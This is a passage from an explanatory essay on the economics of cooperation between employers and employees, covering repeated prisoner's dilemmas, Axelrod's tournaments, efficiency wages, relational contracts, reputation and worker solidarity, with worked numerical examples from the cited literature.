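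Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose a boss repeatedly treats an employee fairly for two months and then demands a month of unpaid overtime, while the employee works well throughout. The boss averages about 3.67 a month and the employee 2. The boss will exploit the employee every month from then on if the employee ever slackens, and the employee will stop making an effort if the boss demands more than one bad month in three. At δ = 0.9, neither side gains by breaking this arrangement, even in the month when the employee gets 0. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a similar example on a different scale, in which one player averages 2⅓ and the other 1⅓.

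A very patient employee with nowhere else to go might put up with worse. The boss could be fair only slightly more than one month in three, and the employee's average would still be above 1. With an outside option worth 2, the same employee would leave if the average fell below 2. A better outside option therefore weakens the threat that keeps an employee working well, but it also limits how bad the terms can get.

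The essay argues that this makes many repeated dilemmas harder than a stag hunt, because there are several good outcomes and the two sides disagree about which is best. Each side may also be enforcing a different outcome. An employee might have decided to stop trying after the first unpaid weekend, while the boss has decided to stop being fair after the first refusal to work one. They then end up in permanent defection, though both would prefer either arrangement. As one remedy, the essay suggests punishing only conduct that is worse than expected. An employee who expected one bad month in three then has no reason to object to a boss who turns out to be fairer.

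A shared norm can also settle which arrangement the two are in. The norm of "a fair day's work for a fair day's pay", which Leibenstein discussed, could do this, although he explained such norms mainly by habit and peer pressure. In a repeated game the norm depends less on habit, because an employee may also follow it in the expectation that the boss would otherwise stop treating them fairly. The theory doesn't predict which norm a workplace will end up with, or whether it will be a good one.

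### Jobs with a known end

Suppose an employee has a twelve-month contract that both sides know the firm will not renew. In the twelfth month, neither has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In the eleventh, both know they will defect next month whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to the tenth month, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. If both players know which round is last and are certain that the other is selfish and logical, they will defect from the start, however long the contract.

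People rarely behave this way. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, noted that players in many experiments cooperated for at least some time and earned more than the theory predicted. Their explanation kept the players rational and selfish but added a small doubt about what kind of player the other is.

An employee may think there is a small chance that the boss always plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the employee's previous move. Otherwise, the boss is selfish and calculating. A selfish boss who exploits the employee early on reveals this at once, and by backward induction both then defect until the end. So while enough rounds remain, a selfish boss does better by acting like a tit-for-tat player. The employee gains from cooperating with someone who behaves that way, and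 so has a reason to work well whichever kind of boss it is. Near the end, a selfish boss no longer benefits from keeping up the pretence.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on *q* but not on the length of the game. A longer contract therefore adds rounds of cooperation without extending the period of defection at the end. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another would leave both better off, then with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula in the proof rules out defection while more than 3 + 6/*q* rounds remain, which is 63 rounds when *q* is one in ten.

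Sixty-three monthly rounds take more than five years, so the proof guarantees nothing about a twelve-month contract. If the boss and employee can react to each other every working day, it covers all but about the last three months. The true figures are probably lower, since Kreps and colleagues pointed out that their limits are loose. For example, an employee who was certain of facing tit-for-tat would defect only in the last round, but the formula allows for defection in the last nine.

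The doubt can be very slight. In one variation, the employee knows that the boss is selfish, but the boss isn't sure that the employee knows. The boss keeps up the act in the hope of fooling the employee, and the employee pretends to be fooled because both profit from the act. But some doubts don't help. If the only doubt is whether one player prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, both still defect throughout. The other player is known to be selfish and will defect at the end, so even a player who prefers cooperation has to defect too. If each has this doubt about the other, cooperation until near the end is possible, though not certain.

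Open-ended employment avoids the problem more simply, because backward induction needs a known last round to start from. Every job ends eventually, but in most months neither side knows when. The job can be short as long as its end is uncertain. If the players are perfectly patient and the job has a 50 per cent chance of ending after each month, it will last two months on average, yet δ is 1/2 and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Backward induction rules out mutual cooperation in a job known to last exactly ten years.

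Boss and employee may be able to cooperate even when the job has a fixed end date. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper, proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation. Common knowledge requires both players to know the number, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on. It is missing if a temporary employee's manager has hinted at an extension, or if the employee suspects that the manager has not read the contract closely.

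### Mistakes and forgiveness

The calculations so far assume that each side sees exactly what the other did. In practice, a boss may mistake a difficult week for a lazy one, or an employee may blame the boss for a late payment that was the bank's fault. Under grim trigger, one such mistake ends cooperation permanently.

Tit-for-tat is milder, but two people who both play it can still fall into a cycle of retaliation. Suppose a boss and an employee have been cooperating, and in March the boss wrongly concludes that the employee shirked. In April the boss exploits the employee, who is still working well. In May the employee retaliates by shirking, while the boss, who saw good work in April, is fair. In June the boss responds to the shirking by exploiting the employee again. They keep taking turns, each believing the other started it, and each averages 2.5 a month instead of 3.

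Only another mistake can break the pattern, and that mistake may leave both players defecting permanently. If each player's move is occasionally wrong at random, two tit-for-tat players will eventually spend a quarter of their time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns exploiting each other. Their average payoff is then 2.25 per round, the same as if each chose by tossing a coin. Rarer mistakes delay this but do not change the long-run average. With a 1 per cent chance of error on each side, the first mistake comes after about fifty rounds on average, which is over four years if a round is a month and about ten weeks if it is a working day.

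One remedy is to let some defections pass. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also answers defection with cooperation some of the time, say a third. In the example above, each retaliation then has a one in three chance of not happening, and the first time one doesn't, both sides go back to cooperating. On average, two retaliations would happen before that.

A boss who forgives too often gives the employee a reason to shirk. An employee who shirks once gains 2, then loses 3 the next month if the boss retaliates while the employee is working well again. If the boss retaliates two times out of three, the expected loss is 2, so a patient employee gains nothing by shirking. If the boss retaliates only half the time, the expected loss falls to 1.5, and the employee benefits from shirking occasionally. With a less patient employee, the boss would have to retaliate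 somewhat more often.

Another remedy is to punish for a limited time. Suppose that after any defection both sides defect for two months and then start afresh. A shirker loses 2δ + 2δ² from the punishment, which outweighs the gain of 2 if δ is above about 0.62. Grim trigger would work with δ as low as 0.5, but a monthly δ near 0.957 is high enough for the milder punishment to work too. An honest misunderstanding then leads to two bad months instead of ending cooperation permanently.

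There are also contrite strategies, in which a player who defected by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating. This suits an employee who knows they missed a deadline, but not one who did the work and whose boss failed to notice, because that employee doesn't know why they are being punished. They would do better to ask. Talk could not change the incentives in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game both sides gain from clearing up a false accusation. A shirker would also claim to have been misunderstood, so the boss may still want to see the work.

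### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of the popular advice about repeated dilemmas comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. People submitted programs, and each program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The program with the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against a small field. Axelrod then invited new entries, and tit-for-tat won again, this time among 63. In the second tournament, entrants did not know how long a game would last, so they could not write programs that planned to defect in the final round.

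Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to being nice, meaning never the first to defect, as well as quick to retaliate, forgiving, simple and free of envy. Because tit-for-tat never defects first, it can never outscore its partner in a game. It won by doing well together with many different partners. Bosses and employees who treat a job as a contest can learn from this, since neither has to come out ahead of the other to do well.

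Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original program code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 per cent. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but can escape alternating retaliation and mutual defection, and it checks every 25 moves whether the opponent is worth cooperating with. Tit-for-tat's original win was therefore not a fluke, though another program could have won with different random numbers.

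The other programs in the second tournament suited tit-for-tat, because entrants knew it had won the first and many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 per cent chance of error, this fell to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The winner of this version cooperated slightly less than average, so forgiveness was not the only trait that helped. The test is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have prepared for errors if Axelrod had told them to expect any.

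Changing the opponents also changed the ranking. After Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a later tournament, two generous strategies similar to tit-for-tat came first and third, and tit-for-tat came fourth. In a much more varied field of 272 strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, in sixteenth place. Most of the strategies above it came from computer training rather than human design. They cooperated with each other and seemed to take advantage of weaker opponents.

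Axelrod also ran a simulation of evolution, in which strategies that scored well became more common. Cooperation did well there too, but Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced this to Axelrod's limited set of strategies, which left out the equilibrium in which everyone always defects. When Nachbar included that equilibrium in games of a fixed length, cooperation could do well for long periods but eventually died out.

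The tournaments also gave their players a longer future than most jobs do. Axelrod set the chance of a game ending after each move at 0.346 per cent, about a tenth of the share of American jobs that end each month, and the games he used averaged 151 moves. If each move stood for a month, the average game would last more than twelve years. The programs could not quit, find a better partner or fire anyone, so a program that exploited its partner still had to play the same partner on the next move. A boss with a queue of applicants who don't know how he treats employees can exploit one employee and then hire another.

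## Wages, bonuses and dismissal as promises backed by future work

The players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cannot pay each other. Economists who study employment added payments to the model and let the two sides agree beforehand on what each will do. In this modified model, even a boss with a queue of applicants can get good work.

### A wage worth keeping

A firm can make dismissal costly for an employee by paying them more than they would get elsewhere. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) worked out how high the wage has to be.

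In their model, an employee either works, which takes effort, or shirks, which takes none. The firm cannot watch everyone all the time, so it catches a shirker only after a while, and then fires them. Suppose effort costs the employee the equivalent of 40 a month, and the firm takes two months on average to catch a shirker. Shirking then saves about 80 before it costs the employee the job, so the employee works only if having the job is worth at least 80 more than losing it. The lowest wage that achieves this is:

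w = z + e + (e/q)(b/u + r)

Here e is the cost of effort, q the monthly rate at which the firm catches shirkers, z the unemployment benefit, b the monthly rate at which jobs end for other reasons, u the unemployment rate and r the monthly interest rate. With e = 40, q = 0.5, b = 0.03, r = 0.01 and no benefit, the results are:

| Unemployment rate | Average time out of work | Lowest wage that prevents shirking |
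|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 months | 64.8 |
| 5% | 1.8 months | 88.8 |
| 4% | 1.4 months | 100.8 |

In the model, each firm tries to discourage shirking by paying more than the others, but when they all do so, none offers a better wage than the rest. Firms hire fewer people at the higher wage, however, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. People without jobs would gladly work for less, but a firm that hired them at a lower wage would expect them to shirk. Full employment is impossible in the model because a dismissed shirker would find work at once. If an employee produces 100 a month, no firm can afford the wage needed to prevent shirking once unemployment falls to 4 per cent.

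Anything that softens dismissal raises the required wage. An unemployment benefit of 10 adds 10 to every wage in the table. High turnover also raises the required wage, because employees who expect to leave soon have less to lose. Shapiro and Stiglitz did not think that most unemployment arises this way. They expected the effect to matter most in lower-paid manual jobs, and less where losing a job already means moving house or giving up skills that no other firm wants.

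The threat of dismissal also depends on the firm firing the people who actually shirk. As Fahn and colleagues point out, a firm that replaces an employee with an equally skilled one at the same wage gains nothing, so it has no reason to invent an accusation. But a firm can gain from a false accusation if it holds a deposit that the employee forfeits by shirking. It can also gain if it underpays people when they are young and promises to make up for it later, because it saves money by firing them just before their pay rises. Shapiro and Stiglitz thought that concern for its reputation would only partly restrain such a firm, because recruits seldom know whether earlier dismissals were fair.

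### Whether the firm will go on paying

An employee who has already received March's wage cannot increase it by working hard. They work for the prospect of a good wage in April and afterwards, but paying 89 in March does not commit the firm to paying 89 in April. An efficiency wage is therefore a promise about the future, and Shapiro and Stiglitz had not fully explained why the firm would keep it. Fahn and colleagues credit this objection to Carmichael (1985).

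In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (2023), a retrospective on their earlier work, MacLeod and Malcomson draw a different objection from the same critique. Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that a firm can only pay a flat wage and fire shirkers. If the firm could also promise a bonus for good work, it would not have to make the job so attractive, and unemployment would not necessarily follow.

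### Adding up what the two sides would lose

MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) did not assume any particular form of pay. They asked which agreements a firm and an employee could keep if both can see how well the employee works but neither can prove it in court. Economists now call such an agreement a relational contract, which no court can enforce and which both sides keep because they would lose future gains by breaking it. The term came from legal scholars, who had noticed how much business people rely on such agreements.

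Each month, the firm first commits to a fixed wage, which a court can enforce. The employee then decides how hard to work. The firm sees the result and decides whether to pay a bonus, and either side can then leave. If the job lasted only one month, the firm would pay no bonus and the employee would make no effort.

Now suppose the relationship continues. Good work produces 100 a month and costs the employee 40 in effort, leaving 60 for the two to share. If they part, the firm can get 25 a month elsewhere and the employee 20, for a total of 45. Staying together therefore yields a surplus of 15 a month.

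An employee who shirks saves 40, but loses the bonus and any future gain from staying in the relationship. Working well is worthwhile if:

bonus + employee's future gain ≥ 40

A firm that withholds the bonus saves that amount, but loses its own future gain. Paying is worthwhile if:

firm's future gain ≥ bonus

Adding the two conditions together makes the bonus cancel out:

employee's future gain + firm's future gain ≥ 40

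The left-hand side is the whole surplus of 15 a month, starting next month, which is worth 15δ/(1 − δ) today. It reaches 40 when δ is 40/55, or about 0.73. In general, with an effort cost of c and a monthly surplus of S, the condition is:

δ ≥ c/(c + S)

Both sides will keep to the agreement only if the joint gain covers the cost of effort. MacLeod and Malcomson proved that when it does, some combination of wage and bonus will hold them to it, provided that each side does at least as well as it would elsewhere.

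### Only one side has to be trustworthy

In the two-move dilemma, the boss and the employee must each have enough to lose. Here, only the total matters, because pay can be arranged to suit whichever side has more at stake. At δ = 0.8, the future surplus is worth 60, and the two could share it in any of these ways:

| Employee's part of the monthly surplus | Total monthly pay | Bonus that both sides would honour |
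|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75 | none |
| 7.5 | 67.5 | 10 to 30 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 to 60 |

The top row shows an efficiency wage. The employee has 60 to lose, so he works well without a bonus. The firm has nothing to lose, so no employee could trust it to pay one. In the bottom row, the employee would be just as well off elsewhere and works only for the bonus, which must be at least 40 to cover the effort. The firm pays because it would lose 60 by refusing.

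The top row describes a boss who can replace any employee at no cost. Such a boss can still get good work from an employee who values the job, but the employee can do without trust in the boss only if a court will enforce the wages or the boss pays them in advance. A boss with nothing to lose would still break a promise of a promotion or a lighter workload.

Carmichael's question about April's wage also has an answer in this model. If the firm offers less than 75, the employee treats the agreement as broken and stops making an effort. The firm then gets no more than the 25 it could get elsewhere, so it gains nothing by cutting the wage. But this works only if both sides regard a wage cut as a breach, so the agreement depends on a shared understanding of fair conduct as well as on money.

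A deposit or severance pay does not make any more agreements possible. If the employee hands over a deposit of 30, dismissal costs the employee 30 more, but the firm also gains 30 more by falsely accusing the employee, so their combined incentive to keep the agreement is unchanged. MacLeod and Malcomson thought this might help explain why firms seldom negotiate such terms, even though economists had often recommended them.

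The condition does not determine who gets the surplus. In later work, MacLeod and Malcomson assumed that people follow whatever norm makes the market most efficient, and found that the surplus goes to the more plentiful side. If there are more workers than jobs, firms pay efficiency wages and some people cannot find work. If there are more jobs than workers, firms pay bonuses, keep the surplus, and leave some vacancies unfilled. MacLeod and Malcomson expect efficiency wages where jobs are expensive to create, as in a factory full of machinery, and cite Ford's offer of five dollars a day. They expect bonuses, which sales staff often receive, where jobs are cheap to create. These cases fit the theory, but other explanations might fit them too.

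The firm may see only an employee's results, which depend partly on luck. Levin extended the theory to this case in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003). According to MacLeod and Malcomson's account, the best arrangement under certain technical conditions is a single bonus for results above some threshold. The firm can credibly promise only a limited amount, and the incentive is strongest when all of it goes to the results most likely to reflect hard work. A sliding scale would spend part of it on other results.

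### Better alternatives can weaken cooperation

Suppose the joint outside payoff rises from 45 to 55. The firm and the employee still do better together, with 60 a month, but the surplus falls from 15 to 5 and the required δ rises to 40/45, or about 0.89. At δ = 0.8, the future surplus is worth only 20, less than the 40 the employee would save by shirking. The result is the same whether the extra 10 comes from a better job offer for the employee or a cheaper replacement for the firm.

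The boss and employee may save the relationship by agreeing on an easier version of the job. If it produces 74 and takes 15 in effort, it leaves a surplus of 4 a month. At δ = 0.8 the future surplus is worth 16, just enough to outweigh the 15 the employee would save by shirking. The total to be shared falls only from 60 to 59, while the employee's temptation to shirk falls much further.

If both sides could immediately find equally good partners, the surplus would be zero. Starting new relationships slowly is one way to create a surplus. Fahn and colleagues describe work by Ghosh and Ray in which people give little to a new partner at first and more over time. Suppose a new pair produces a joint payoff of 30 instead of 60 in each of its first two months. At δ = 0.9, the two sides together lose 27 + 24.3 = 51.3 by starting again, which is more than the temptation of 40. But a new pair would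 gain by skipping the slow start, so the partners need either a firm custom or some real doubt about each other to stop them.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed in 1994 that better law can also weaken informal cooperation. In a single deal, an enforceable contract can only help, as Watson (2021) explains in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*. In Watson's example, a worker can do nothing or choose one of three projects. The manager sees the choice, but a court sees only a signal that may or may not appear.

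| Project | Worker's cost | Manager's revenue | Chance of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 19 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 1/4 |
| C | 22 | 28 | 1 |

Project A is the best, since it creates a gain of 8 and the others each create 6. But a court-enforced bonus for the signal cannot make the worker choose A, because the bonus would have to be at least 40 for the worker to prefer A to B, and at most 22 for the worker to prefer A to C. In a single deal, the boss and worker therefore have to settle for B or C, which is still better than getting nothing, as they would without a court.

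When the two deal with each other repeatedly and no court can use the signal, breaking their agreement leaves them with nothing, so project A has a surplus of 8. The worker's temptation is the 11 saved by doing no work, so the required δ is 11/19, or about 0.58. If a court can use the signal, they can still do B or C under a formal contract after a breach and gain 6, so the surplus from A shrinks to 2. The enforceable bonus also reduces the temptation, but only to 3 at best, when the bonus is 28. The required δ is then 3/5, or 0.60. If δ is 0.59, a better legal system therefore makes project A unsustainable and reduces their joint gain from 8 to 6.

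The loss occurs only in a narrow range here, and a formal contract can easily do more good than harm. If the boss and employee would rather part than continue under the formal contract alone, that contract reduces the temptation to break the informal agreement without softening the consequences of breaking it. The formal contract can do harm when it is good enough to fall back on but still much worse than the informal agreement.

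### When one side cannot see the other's position

A firm may withhold a bonus because it is dishonest or because it is short of cash, and employees can seldom tell which. In a 2013 model by Jin Li and Niko Matouschek, as summarised by Fahn and colleagues, paying sometimes becomes unusually expensive for the firm, and only the firm knows when. If employees forgave every missed bonus, the firm would claim to be short of cash every month. The firm must therefore face some penalty for missing a bonus, even when its excuse is true.

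Employees penalize missed payments by working less hard. If the firm keeps missing payments, effort gradually falls and the promised bonus rises, until each reaches a limit. When the firm can afford it again, it pays the large bonus and effort returns to its old level, until the next shortage restarts the cycle. Both sides are following the best agreement available to them, even in the slack months, which an outsider might mistake for a collapse in morale.

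Recovery may be less complete if the firm has changed how people work in the meantime. *Rulebooks in Relational Contracts* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2019) describes a firm that can either ask employees to use their judgment or give them a standard procedure. Using judgment produces better results but takes more effort, so it requires a larger bonus. After several missed bonuses, employees no longer trust the firm to pay that much, so the firm falls back on the procedure, which requires a smaller bonus.

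Once the shortage has passed, the firm can ask employees to use their judgment again, but they now know an easier way of doing the job that often works. To stop them using it, the firm has to give them a larger share of the surplus. That leaves the firm with less to lose, so the next shortage does more damage. Li and colleagues mention Hewlett-Packard, which gave its divisions much freedom in the 1970s, centralised in the early 1980s and loosened control again within a decade. The example illustrates the kind of pattern they wanted to explain but doesn't test their explanation.

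A firm may also hide how easily it could do without the employee. In the bottom row of the earlier table, δ is 0.8 and the firm promises a bonus of 40. A firm that could get 25 elsewhere would lose 60 by breaking the promise, so it pays, while one that could get 35 elsewhere would lose only 20, so it keeps the money. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), Halac showed that if the firm has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its alternatives, promise strong incentives and then break its promise. If the employee has the bargaining power, the firm wants to exaggerate its alternatives to get a larger share. An employer's claim that it can't manage without an employee is therefore weak evidence that it will pay the bonus.

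A firm may not know how much its employees dislike hard work. MacLeod and Malcomson modelled such a firm, which pays no bonuses and starts everyone in the lowest of several ranks. It demands more work for promotion to a rank than for staying in it, so people rise until the next promotion is no longer worth the effort. The firm has a reason to keep its promises of promotion because its profit comes from employees still trying to rise, who work harder than others on the same pay.

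### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

All these agreements depend on a threat to end cooperation, and carrying out that threat may hurt both sides. Suppose an employee shirks in March. In April, the relationship is still worth 15 a month more than parting, so both sides would gain by forgetting the matter and starting again. But an employee who expects this in March has no reason to work. The threat could therefore fail even if it is an equilibrium, because the two would agree to abandon it.

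One solution is to punish the offender without wasting the surplus. The economist Eric van Damme showed in 1989 how to do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Levin applied the idea to employment. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the firm and the employee have been sharing the surplus equally, with a fixed wage of 47.5 and a bonus of 20. If the employee shirks, they stay together but change the fixed wage to 20 and the bonus to 40. The employee is then no better off than they would be elsewhere, and loses as much as if the firm had fired them. The firm gains 7.5 a month, so it has no reason to return to the old terms. If the firm cheats, they change to a fixed wage of 75 with no bonus, and the employee has no reason to return to the old terms.

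This works when both sides care only about how much money they receive on average. If one of them dislikes risk, there may be no agreement that is safe from renegotiation. The solution also requires people to accept a permanently worse deal calmly and keep working well. Fahn and colleagues report that the theorists Pearce and Stacchetti doubt that such strict tests match how people think and behave.

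A boss who can replace a shirker with an equally good employee loses nothing by firing the shirker, so has no reason to be talked out of it. But if the employee can just as easily find another good job, dismissal is no punishment. MacLeod and Malcomson also found that, under one definition of renegotiation, a market cannot have both unemployed workers and unfilled jobs, because the unemployed workers and the firms with vacancies would reach agreements with each other.

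Miller and Watson model the bargaining itself. At the start of each period, the two sides negotiate over what to do next, and their past conduct affects what will happen if the talks fail. Someone who has just broken a promise would suffer more from a breakdown, and so has to accept a worse deal. Bargaining of this kind leaves fewer possible punishments, and therefore less cooperation, than the earlier theory allows. In MacLeod and Malcomson's model, bargaining power affects only how the two sides divide the surplus, but in Miller and Watson's, the surplus itself is larger when the employee has more bargaining power.

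## How coworkers, recruits and other employers change the incentives

A seasonal worker who leaves next month cannot punish a boss for withholding a promised bonus, but the next recruit can do so by refusing the job, provided they know what happened. When each recruit learns how the boss treated earlier workers, a series of short jobs gives the boss much the same incentives as one long relationship.

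### A firm that outlasts its workers

In *Corporate culture and economic theory*, Kreps (1990) used the trust game to build an account of the firm on this idea. The payoffs below come from *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a set of study notes on the chapter. Here a worker replaces the buyer in the notes, and a firm replaces the seller.

| | Firm | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Worker stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Worker trusts, firm honours the trust | 1 | 1 |
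| Worker trusts, firm abuses the trust | 2 | −1 |

In a single deal, the firm would abuse the worker's trust, so the worker doesn't take the job. Now suppose the firm operates indefinitely, each worker stays for one period, and workers take the job only if the firm has never abused anyone's trust. Abusing trust brings the firm 2 once and nothing afterwards. Honouring it brings 1 every period, for a total present value of 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the firm's discount factor. Honouring trust is therefore at least as profitable as abusing it if δ is 1/2 or more.

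This δ depends on how long the firm lasts, so high staff turnover does not weaken the firm's incentive to treat employees well, as long as recruits know how it treated their predecessors. This applies even in hotels and restaurants, where high turnover shortens the time a boss and employee can expect to work together.

Bosses come and go too, so Kreps separated the firm's name from the person running it. Suppose each owner runs the firm for one period, buying its name at the start and selling it at the end for the same price *p*. An owner who honours trust earns 1 and gets *p* back. An owner who abuses it earns 2 but cannot sell the name. If *p* is more than 1, honouring trust is better, so even an owner about to retire has a reason to treat the last workers fairly. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, emphasises that the name has this effect only if the people making decisions have a stake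 in it. A salaried manager about to leave may have no such stake.

The name is valuable only because people expect it to be. Nothing in the model determines *p*, and if workers expected every firm to abuse them, all names would be worthless. The name would also be worthless if everyone knew who its last owner would be. That owner could not resell the name and so would abuse any worker who came. Workers would therefore stay away, and nobody would buy the name from the previous owner. By backward induction, the same is true for every earlier owner.

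Workers also need to agree on what counts as abuse. A contract cannot cover everything that might happen, and in most jobs the employer decides how to deal with the unexpected. Kreps interpreted corporate culture partly as a set of principles that help people judge such decisions. For example, if a firm's principle is that nobody loses pay when orders fall, its workers can easily tell when the firm has broken that principle.

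### How long recruits can doubt a fair boss

In Kreps's model, the firm can end up trusted by everyone or by nobody. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a small doubt about the boss's character can rule out the outcome without trust. The payoffs below come from an example in Mailath's *Reputation Effects* (2007), with a boss and recruits in place of a firm and its customers.

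| | Recruit commits to the job | Recruit does the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **Boss is fair** | Boss 2, recruit 3 | Boss 0, recruit 2 |
| **Boss exploits** | Boss 3, recruit 0 | Boss 1, recruit 1 |

Each recruit stays for one period and knows how the boss treated everyone before. A recruit does better by committing if the boss is more than 50 per cent likely to be fair. In a single period, a selfish boss gains by exploiting the recruit whether or not the recruit commits, so the recruit does the minimum and each gets a payoff of 1.

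Suppose recruits think there is a 1 per cent chance that this boss always acts fairly, no matter what. If a recruit thinks fair treatment is less than 50 per cent likely and receives it anyway, the chance that the boss always acts fairly more than doubles, because Bayes' rule divides it by the probability the recruit had given to fair treatment. Six such doublings take it above 64 per cent, and a seventh would take it above 100, which is impossible. So if the boss is consistently fair, recruits can think fair treatment less than 50 per cent likely in at most six periods.

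Wolitzky's *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024) gives the general limit as log μ/log *q*, where μ is the initial chance that the boss always acts fairly and *q* is the confidence recruits need. If recruits needed 90 per cent confidence, the limit would be 43 periods. If they needed 50 per cent confidence but μ were one in a thousand, it would be nine.

In the worst case for a fair boss, all six periods of doubt come first. The boss gets 0 in each of them and 2 in every later period, for a weighted average of 2δ⁶. With a new recruit every month and a monthly δ of 0.99, this is 1.88, well above the 1 that a known exploiter gets. With a new recruit every year and a yearly δ of 0.9, it is only 1.06. A good reputation is therefore worth more to a boss who hires often.

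In every equilibrium a selfish boss gets at least this much, because they could always choose to be fair. The boss may do better by eventually exploiting someone, so the result does not guarantee that every recruit is treated well. Recruits only have to expect fair treatment next time, and can do so without concluding that the boss is kind.

The calculation assumes that even a doubtful recruit takes the job and sees how the boss behaves. If doubtful recruits stay away, a boss they initially give a 1 per cent chance of being trustworthy may never get to show it. Levine and Fudenberg noted that their result needs modifying when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same to observers. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe a model in which customers learn nothing about a firm that nobody hires. Likewise, recruits can't tell a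 fair boss from an exploitative one if neither has any staff. To get started, the boss might have to pay in advance, hire people who already know them, or offer a short trial in which a recruit risks little.

A firm may fail before recruits come to trust it. If it has a 20 per cent chance of closing in each period in which recruits doubt it, it has only a 26 per cent chance of surviving six such periods. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, proves that if the players' actions can end the game for good, reputation may be useless even to a patient player whose conduct everyone sees. Luo also finds that reputation works again if fair conduct is worthwhile despite the risk of closure and recruits who hold the same beliefs about the boss act in the same way.

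### Whether more observers help

The threat that all workers will leave if any one is cheated may not deter a boss, who can cheat them all at once. Suppose a boss has ten identical workers, can gain 10 by cheating any one of them, and expects each worker's future work to be worth 6. If only the victims would leave, the boss makes a net gain of 4 for each worker cheated. If all ten would leave after a single betrayal, a boss who cheated one worker would gain 10 and lose 60. But a boss who cheated all ten at once would gain 100 and lose 60, for a net gain of 40. Both the gain and the loss are ten times what they are when one worker is cheated and only that worker leaves.

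*Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship* (Levin, 2002) showed that solidarity can help when the relationships differ. Suppose the boss can gain 10 by cheating either of two workers. The first worker's future work is worth 6 to the boss, and the second's is worth 20.

| | Boss's gain | Loss if only victims leave | Loss if both leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat the first worker | 10 | 6 | 26 |
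| Cheat the second worker | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| Cheat both | 20 | 26 | 26 |

If only victims leave, the boss does best to cheat the first worker and be fair to the second. If both workers would leave when either is cheated, the boss does best to be fair to both, because cheating the first would also mean losing the second's future work. But if the second worker's future work were worth only 12, the boss would lose just 18 when both left and would gain by cheating both, so the second worker would be safer if only victims left.

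The timing of bonuses also matters, because the boss can cheat ten identical workers at once only if their bonuses are all due together. If the bonuses are due in different months, the boss gains 10 by cheating the first worker but loses 60. Similarly, a series of recruits restrains a firm because the firm cannot cheat next year's recruits today.

According to Levin, solidarity among workers helps most when the firm keeps a large share of the future gains. The firm's share gives it a reason to keep its promises to every worker, while a worker's share motivates only that worker. A union can help workers respond together to a broken promise, but it may undo some of this benefit if it also wins them a larger share of the gains. Solidarity is also more useful among workers who can do each other's jobs, because the firm would lose little if only one of them left.

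Solidarity makes it harder for a firm to lay people off. The remaining workers may not know whether a layoff was necessary and, as with missed bonuses, they cannot always accept the firm's excuse. In Levin's model, some of them therefore have to leave even after a necessary layoff. A firm that expects to need fewer people later may do better to tell some workers from the start that their jobs are temporary.

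Levin's example is Microsoft, which employed thousands of long-serving temporary workers in the 1980s and 1990s. They wore orange badges instead of blue ones, and the company did not invite them to its annual picnic or let them use its basketball courts. The president of an agency that supplied some of them said this avoided "a sense of broken trust" when an assignment ended. The example is consistent with the theory, but saving money on benefits could also explain why a firm would use temporary workers.

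### Coworkers who depend on each other

Workers who share the proceeds of their work are playing a public goods game, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. As Fahn and colleagues explain, MacLeod found in 1984 that repeated dealings can solve this problem if the members are patient and would be worse off if they left the team.

A boss can take advantage of this. Che and Yoo (2001) studied two workers who can see each other's effort, while the boss sees only their results. Suppose that working well costs each worker the equivalent of $100 a month and raises their chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent, whatever the other does. If the boss pays each worker for their own success, the bonus has to be $250, which costs the boss an average of $200 per worker.

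The boss could instead pay a bonus only when both succeed. If the workers did not react to each other, each would need a bonus of $312.50, and the average cost would still be $200. But if each would stop trying once the other shirked, a bonus of $216 would be enough at δ = 0.9.

| | A worker's average monthly payoff |
|---|---|
| Both work well | $38 |
| This worker shirks, the other works well | $69 |
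| Both shirk | $35 |

A shirker gains about $31 in the first month and loses nearly $4 in every later one. At δ = 0.9 those losses add up to about $33, so working well is slightly better. The average cost to the boss falls to $138 per worker. This works only if the workers notice each other's shirking and expect each other to make an effort, since both would shirk if each expected the other to.

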